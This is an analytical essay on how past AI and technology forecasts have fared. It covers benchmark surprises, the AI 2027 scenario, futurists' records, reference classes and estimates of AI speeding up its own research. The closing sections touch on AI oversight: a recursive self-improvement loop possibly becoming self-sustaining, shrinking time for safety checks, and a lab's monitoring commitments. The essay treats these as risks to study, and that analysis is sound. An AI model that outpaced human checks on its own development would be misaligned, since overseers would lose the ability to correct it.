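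The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

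That is a high standard of quality, but it leaves out physical work and allows AI to be more expensive than people. The AI Impacts milestone covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper, yet researchers, surveyed more than a year before the panel, gave an earlier date for it. Definitions alone can't explain this. More generally, Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

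### Forecasts that were too late

Flying cars and Mars landings came later than people forecast or not at all. Many AI forecasts have now made the opposite error, predicting advances later than they happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, checked his own forecasts and those of others over the past 18 months.

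| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
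| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two sets of problems were higher than most, so the typical panellist was further off than Todd. On the "Hard" problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the panel predicted a best score of 14%, but a model reached 33%.

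Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he forecast something between the old pace and the new one. He also misunderstood how test scores grow. It is often more accurate to assume that the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by the same factor every year than to assume that the score rises by the same number of points. For example, when a score rises 8 points in a year, from 2% to 10%, the odds rise from 0.020 to 0.111, a factor of about 5.4.

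| Year | Same points each year | Same factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 38% |
| 4 | 26% | 77% |
| 5 | 34% | 95% |

A forecaster who adds the same number of points to a test score each year will predict scores that are far too low in the middle years, even if the underlying progress is steady. This mistake alone could lead a whole panel to underestimate progress on many tests at once, so the misses in the table are not independent evidence.

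Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the problems and published a corrected set in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable, but the errors alone can't explain a rise from 40% to 94%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but mathematicians may need years to validate the result.

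In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The computer can't check whether the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, but people can read that part. Because Alpoge worked on the proof too, it may not count as AI solving the problem alone. Still, a date of 2054 now looks decades too late. Zvi also wrote that AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing, so the bestseller forecast for 2034 may still be about right.

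Well-known public promises have mostly erred in the other direction, by predicting advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 forecasts, of which five had come due by September. One correctly predicted that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and that by 2025 it would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, and be smarter than any human. The site deliberately picks the most prominent forecasts, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't represent forecasts in general.

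AI's scores on well-defined problems rose faster than forecasters expected, while claims that it would replace workers were premature. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Revenue also grew faster than expected, although it measures what customers pay rather than performance on well-defined problems. Todd suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" when AI company leaders say it.

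How closely events have followed the *AI 2027* scenario depends on the measure. Todd reports that they have moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario. But in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one writer pointed out that, by the scenario team's own estimate in early 2026, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. According to that writer, the team's much higher overall score of 65% came mostly from things like test results and data centre construction. A member of the team replied that the AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's forecast. By November the team thought the speed-up was ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a year, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

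### Chess, conversation and puzzles

People in AI often complain that critics change the goal whenever a machine reaches it. Sometimes critics have done this, but in other cases the machine's success showed that the test measured less than people had thought.

In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that someone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and might not always want to play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, against 2882 for the highest-rated human ever, so it would be expected to score 98.8% of the points against that player.

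After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people decided that chess didn't require much intelligence. This redefinition was reasonable. Hofstadter had made the testable claim that a computer chess champion would be able to do other things too, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer champion came true 29 years late, but the idea that such a machine would be generally intelligent was wrong.

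**The Turing test.** In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing forecast that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33% of the judges at a London event. Critics said the judges had excused its mistakes because of its supposed age and poor English. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat with a human and a computer at once for five minutes, then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, they picked it as the human 73% of the time.

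Computers have passed Turing's test by his own standard, though later than he forecast. Anyone who once accepted that standard and now rejects it has moved the goalposts, but there is a good reason to reject it. In the same experiment, people mistook ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, so reaching Turing's 30% doesn't take much.

In 2002, long before any program passed the Turing test, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass a stricter version by 2029. Three judges would each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer would have to fool at least two of the judges. According to Shah and colleagues, Metaculus users put the chance of a computer passing by 2029 at 26% in May 2020 and 80% in October 2024. Because Kapor and Kurzweil set the rules in advance, neither can fairly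 accuse the other of changing the standard.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. People found the puzzles fairly easy, but language models solved almost none of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released a harder version in March 2025, and leading models solved most of it within about a year. In March 2026 it released a third version, made up of small games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5% at launch.

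When o3 succeeded on the first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet said that passing it didn't amount to AGI. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that rule, the goal has stayed the same even though the test has been replaced twice in a year, because each new version is another attempt to find such tasks. The replacements can look like moving the goal, partly because the name "ARC-AGI" encourages people to think that a high score means AGI. The first version lasted five years and the second about one.

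On the third version, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains during a long game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) objected that the higher score depended on the surrounding software. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

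The foundation published both scores on the same day, so nobody moved the goal in this case. The 62.7% is the better score for comparing models, because every model ran with the same software. The 99.9% is a reasonable measure of what a customer can now do with Astra, as long as the customer gets the software used for that score. Even by the lower score, the best result rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, so a fourth version of the test may not stay difficult for long either.

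People still don't agree on what would count as AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. This was a small online survey, so the exact shares mean little, but the researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed even though they were all given the same definition.

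Hassabis wants a harder test, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system could do most office work long before it passed that test, so his forecast of 2028 or 2029 would be far bolder if he meant that AI would pass it by then.

The investor Nathan Benaich avoided the problem by giving no definition. Each autumn his *State of AI Report* makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades those from the year before, which few forecasters do. Lee reports that of the ten predictions from 2025, Benaich counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Benaich's rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was simply "AGI 2027". It has no conditions, so his rule can't be applied, and he will have to decide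 what he meant before grading it in autumn 2027.

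## Does the record of failed forecasts lower confidence in AI forecasts?

Many sceptics think it does. Insiders with money at stake confidently predicted flying cars and settlements on Mars, and they were wrong for decades. Insiders with money at stake are now as confident in their forecasts about AI, so sceptics expect those forecasts to fail too.

Whatley and Agar wrote in 2025 that Sam Altman's promise of AGI, like Musk's older promise of self-driving cars, had repeatedly slipped. They don't count an entrepreneur's forecast as evidence, because entrepreneurs profit when investors find a very difficult project plausible. This point is stronger than their question about why Altman worried about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek if he believed that AGI would make market capitalism obsolete. Someone who expects AGI has good reason to build it before a rival does.

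In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), Marcus argues from AI's own record. He notes that Musk was already talking about the singularity in 2017 and that, as far as Marcus knows, none of the executives now announcing it has defined it. He also describes employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly hire people again.

If insiders would announce a near date whether or not the technology was near, we learn very little from their announcements. Suppose founders name a near date 90% of the time when a technology is close and 80% of the time when it isn't. An announcement then multiplies the odds that the technology is close by 0.9/0.8, which raises a 20% chance to 22%. That is a good reason to ignore the founder, but not to go below 20%. To justify a lower estimate, sceptics have to show that whatever stopped flying cars is also an obstacle to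 AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They separate invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use them, such as code editors) and diffusion (people adopting the products and changing how they work). Each moves at its own pace, and in fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect diffusion to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

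One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool sold by the hospital software company Epic. It did well in Epic's own tests, but researchers who checked it in a hospital found that it missed two-thirds of the cases. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan makes the general point that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether a product built on it is useful. This argument would hold even if nobody were biased or dishonest and every forecast of test scores came true.

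### What is different about AI

The usual reply is that AI is an information technology, and past forecasts about information technology did much better than those about vehicles. AI also has measurable trends. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Customers already pay for AI, whereas von Braun's Mars ships needed Congress to fund them for many years before anyone could leave.

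Some of what people forecast has also already happened. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (2026), a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Whatley and Agar's remark about postponement doesn't fit AI researchers in general, whose median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey.

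People who make this reply often add that AI forecasts have mostly been too slow. That was true of many forecasts for 2026, but less so of those for 2025. Epoch AI found that forecasters overestimated progress on that year's benchmarks, though it didn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result. People in the same survey underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions within two years, so a reader can't simply move every AI date earlier.

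The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has checked its own forecasts in unusual detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities the team could measure were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

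The 65% depends on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. Progress in METR's time horizons was slightly ahead of the scenario if one uses a corrected forecast, but a third behind it if one uses the graph that the team first published, which contained an error. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders explains that this figure describes the pace of progress rather than the size of the speed-up. It was low mostly because the team had come to think that AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed.

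If AI progress runs 35% slower than the scenario predicted, its main events would be delayed by only 11 to 18 months. The scenario has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after it was published. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Musk's Mars dates have already slipped by much more. But the team could check only the first nine months of its scenario, and the bold claims come later.

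### Two readings of the futurists' record

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky thinks the record gives no reason to dismiss long-range forecasts. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that took AI risk seriously. He asked the firm Arb Research to score forecasts in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored forecasts that looked at least thirty years ahead. The table shows the forecasts about technology.

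| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, without the unclear ones | Share right, with unclear counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |
| All three | 110 | 106 | 43 | 51% | 42% |

In 1964 Asimov forecast that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning an expedition. He also forecast that much ground traffic would float a foot or two above the road. Most of the forecasts Arb scored had no clear date, so it used the writer's average horizon. The scores therefore measure whether these writers foresaw the right things more than whether they got the year right.

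Luu reached the opposite conclusion from a different sample. He took people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one had a poor record. He rated the physicist Michio Kaku 3% accurate and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, compared with 7% for Kurzweil. For comparison, he added people he remembered as having done well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50%. He admits that picking them from memory may have biased the comparison.

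Karnofsky and Luu differ as much in how they grade forecasts as in which ones they sample. Karnofsky cites two projects that scored Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts. About as many of the forecasts for 2009 were true as false, but among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Even the 2019 result is far better than Luu's 7%. But the two agree on more than their headlines suggest. Karnofsky thinks people often get 40 to 50% of interesting forecasts right and present them with far too much confidence.

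Luu's explanation of which forecasters do well is more useful for judging AI forecasts than either set of percentages. The poor forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to every subject and never seriously examined their past mistakes. The better ones knew a field deeply and learned from their errors. Many AI forecasters rely heavily on exponential trends, as the poor forecasters did, but the AI Futures Project and Todd have published their own forecasting errors, which the futurists Luu studied hardly ever did.

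### The reference class sets the answer

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will reach a milestone by a given year. A reader can base the starting odds that the forecast is right on any of the success rates that studies have found for past forecasts. When the reader judges that everything known about AI in particular, such as test scores and spending, is three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by three.

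| Reference class | Starting chance | After the evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that process information (Kott and Perconti) | 87% | 95% |
| Technologies with physical effects (Kott and Perconti) | 65% | 85% |
| The three writers' technology forecasts (Karnofsky) | 51% | 76% |
| Dated forecasts up to ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 38% | 65% |
| Dated forecasts further ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 14% | 33% |

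The same evidence leaves one reader almost certain of a forecast and another doubtful, because they started with different probabilities. A reader who started at 14% would need evidence about 41 times as likely if the forecast is correct as if it is wrong, just to reach the 87% where someone else began. Very little of what we know about AI is that decisive, so people who argue about AI dates are often arguing about their starting probabilities.

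The gap comes mostly from whether the graders checked the date and partly from the kind of technology. No study seems to have graded dated forecasts about information technology separately, so any estimate is rough. In Kott and Perconti's study, the odds of success for information technology forecasts were about 2.1 times those for the whole list. If the same advantage holds for dated forecasts, the success rate rises from 38% to about 56% for forecasts up to ten years ahead, and from 14% to about 26% for longer ones. A sensible starting estimate of the chance that an AI forecast gets the date roughly right is therefore perhaps a half for forecasts up to ten years ahead and a quarter for longer ones.

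A low success rate on Fye and colleagues' test also doesn't mean that the technology will be late, because a forecast fails the test if the event comes much too early as well. If the recent proofs by AI hold up, researchers' forecast of 2054 for AI solving a famous mathematical problem was far too late, but that error would hardly support the argument that AI forecasts are hype.

### Scores and task lengths

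Among AI forecasts, those of test scores and task lengths deserve the most confidence. They resemble the 1967 forecasts about computers, which did well because the trend was steady, so mistakes about the requirements caused only small errors in the predicted dates. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling every 3.5 months, about twice as fast as METR first reported. Suppose a forecaster thinks a job requires AI that can handle 100-hour tasks, but the real requirement is 1,000 hours. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so AI will reach the required level about a year later than forecast at the faster pace and two years later at the slower one.

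The trend could stop, as it did for aircraft speed after 1967. The post considers whether the fast pace is temporary and whether AI could reach the top of these tests without becoming AGI. METR's tasks are mostly about coding, which companies work hard to improve. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures since 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A forecast that a test score will rise for another year or two is therefore fairly safe, but a claim that the score proves some wider ability needs separate evidence.

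### AI doing AI research

Forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development have a much less encouraging precedent. Kurzweil also argued that progress feeds on itself, so that growth in computing would keep getting faster. Engineers did use better computers to design better chips for decades, but the chips improved at a steady rate at best, because the growing difficulty of the work cancelled out the feedback. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

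Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when feedback would win. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Suppose that, after allowing for this, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of *r*%. That leads to another of *r*²%, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

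1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*) percent.

If *r* is below 1, the loop speeds up progress, but progress can't keep accelerating unless companies keep adding researchers and computing power. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without those additions, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that this would happen if each additional point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been around 9%, so *r* is about 9/15, or 0.6. They call this a rough calculation and think the loop has been getting stronger.

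With *r* at 0.6, long-run progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. So AI can more than double the pace of its own development without setting off an "intelligence explosion".

The same month, Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same quantity, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI is speeding up progress by only 11 to 25%. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

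Seven weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its best guess was that AI alone had multiplied the company's pace by about 1.7, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.4. That is below Cunningham's estimate and well above Naam's. It may be too low, because the effect of a loop takes time to build up. Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR, so METR's estimate and his aren't fully independent.

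METR's result also depends a good deal on which models are included. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (Indian Express, 2026) gives the main estimate, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi) says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Kurzweil made a similar choice when he fitted a curve to the history of computing. Luu notes that Kurzweil added a single very old point from before silicon chips, which bent the curve upwards.

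There are better reasons to believe METR than Kurzweil. METR's researchers are outsiders, and according to Zvi they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. By contrast, people who looked closely at Musk's dates expected less than he had promised. But Anthropic supplied the data and the index, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public. The incentives that Whatley and Agar describe therefore apply here too.

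Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. In informal polls, those using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This could be consistent with a company that moves only 1.7 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/12),

which equals 1.7 when *s* is about 45%. Even infinitely fast AI on that 45% would then raise the overall speed-up only to about 1.8, so any further gain would have to come from AI taking over more of the work. The employees may also be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them faster.

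The main disagreement is over how much of the remaining work AI can take over. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could hold it back, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and AI's poor judgement about which experiments to run. Some gains are also limited, since AI can at most double the speed of software that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research is like mathematics, where persistence finds many easy gains that people had missed, and that AI went from useless to excellent at mathematics within a few years.

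METR's investigators saw no significant bottleneck, though readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill had already written that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The history of chips gives a reason to doubt a runaway acceleration, but it's only one case, and computers never did the chip engineers' thinking for them. The forecast that AI will keep speeding up AI research is now well supported. Forecasts that the acceleration will become self-sustaining in 2027, or that it never will, are much more uncertain.

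### Effects that need factories, trials, laws or customers

Past failures count most strongly against forecasts that AI will soon transform medicine, transport or the whole economy. These forecasts are best compared with those for air taxis, cures for cancer and supersonic airliners. In each case, something worked in a laboratory or on a test flight, but its wider success depended on regulators, costs, biology or buyers.

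AI can speed up only some of the steps in developing a drug. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four to discover and eight to test in people and get approved. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the drug still takes 8.4 years. A forecaster who looked only at discovery would overestimate the gain, because patients would get the drug only about 30% sooner. AI might also help run trials or pick drugs that are more likely to pass them, but people would still have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works.

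Noahpinion notes that AI reached mathematicians before truck drivers, and that slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago. In mid-2026 American productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, and AI hadn't significantly disrupted employment. Many people who expected strong AI also expected it to have changed the economy much more by now. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's overall view but concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong to doubt that the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

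The comparison has limits, because much AI software needs no factory or vertiport. A customer can start using a new model the day it comes out, and AI companies' revenue has beaten most forecasts. Adoption is slower where a mistake can kill someone, where the law requires a person to be responsible, or where a company has to reorganise its work before it benefits. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around the motors.

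Success in AI research may not carry over to the rest of the economy, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI itself, from "broad" ones, which produce value elsewhere. Narrow abilities could improve faster and faster for years while the economy changed slowly.

### Doubting the date without doubting the event

Someone can be almost certain that a forecast's date is wrong and still think the event is likely. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes one forecaster's 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Neither happened by the deadline. But by November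 2026, OpenAI had claimed one Millennium problem, and Anthropic's Claude had helped prove another in a proof assistant. The forecasters had the wrong year and the wrong model or company, but AI did much of what they described within a year of the deadline.

The post *Futurism's Track Record* draws a similar lesson from older history. Futurists have been much better at predicting what would become technically possible than at predicting when, and the dates they gave were often too early.

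A reader who stops trusting a date should therefore spread the probability over more years instead of removing it. Suppose someone hears that AGI will arrive by 2028 and doesn't believe it. They might give it a 2% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2066 and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. That puts the chance of AGI at only 4% by the end of 2028, but 48% by the end of 2050.

### Preparing too early or too late

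How much doubt matters depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a measure does harm *H* if AI turns out to develop slowly and brings a benefit *B* if it develops fast. With a chance *p* of fast development, the measure is worth taking if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Letting outside evaluators into AI companies does little harm. If *H* is 1 and *B* is 30, it is worth doing at any chance above about 3%, and even the most pessimistic reference class gives a higher chance than that. A law that stopped the training of large models would do far more harm. If *H* is 10 and *B* is still 30, the chance has to exceed 25%, so someone who starts from 14% should oppose the law and someone who starts from 38% should support it. These values of *H* and *B* are invented, but the threshold for measures that do little harm stays low over a wide range of values.

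Sceptics can fairly object that this reasoning could justify spending to prevent almost any imagined disaster if someone makes *B* large enough. Whatley and Agar point out that money spent on speculative projects doesn't go to education or public health. According to oliviahelens's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI is a normal technology, so they would rather reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. These are good arguments against expensive and irreversible measures, but weak ones against gathering better information.

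Waiting for clear signs is also risky. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model similar to Cunningham's to show that *r* can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be rapid while *r* is still below 1. The speed of progress alone is therefore a poor guide to whether *r* has passed 1. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), adds that if each model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to check that each one is safe before it helps build the next.

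Anthropic has already come close to missing a deadline it set for itself. It had promised to protect its models better against theft and to monitor its AI development more closely by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it hadn't reached that point. METR's estimate for October was about that rate, though mostly on tasks that are easy to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already reached it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said it would publish its own assessment, along with new security measures, in the coming weeks.
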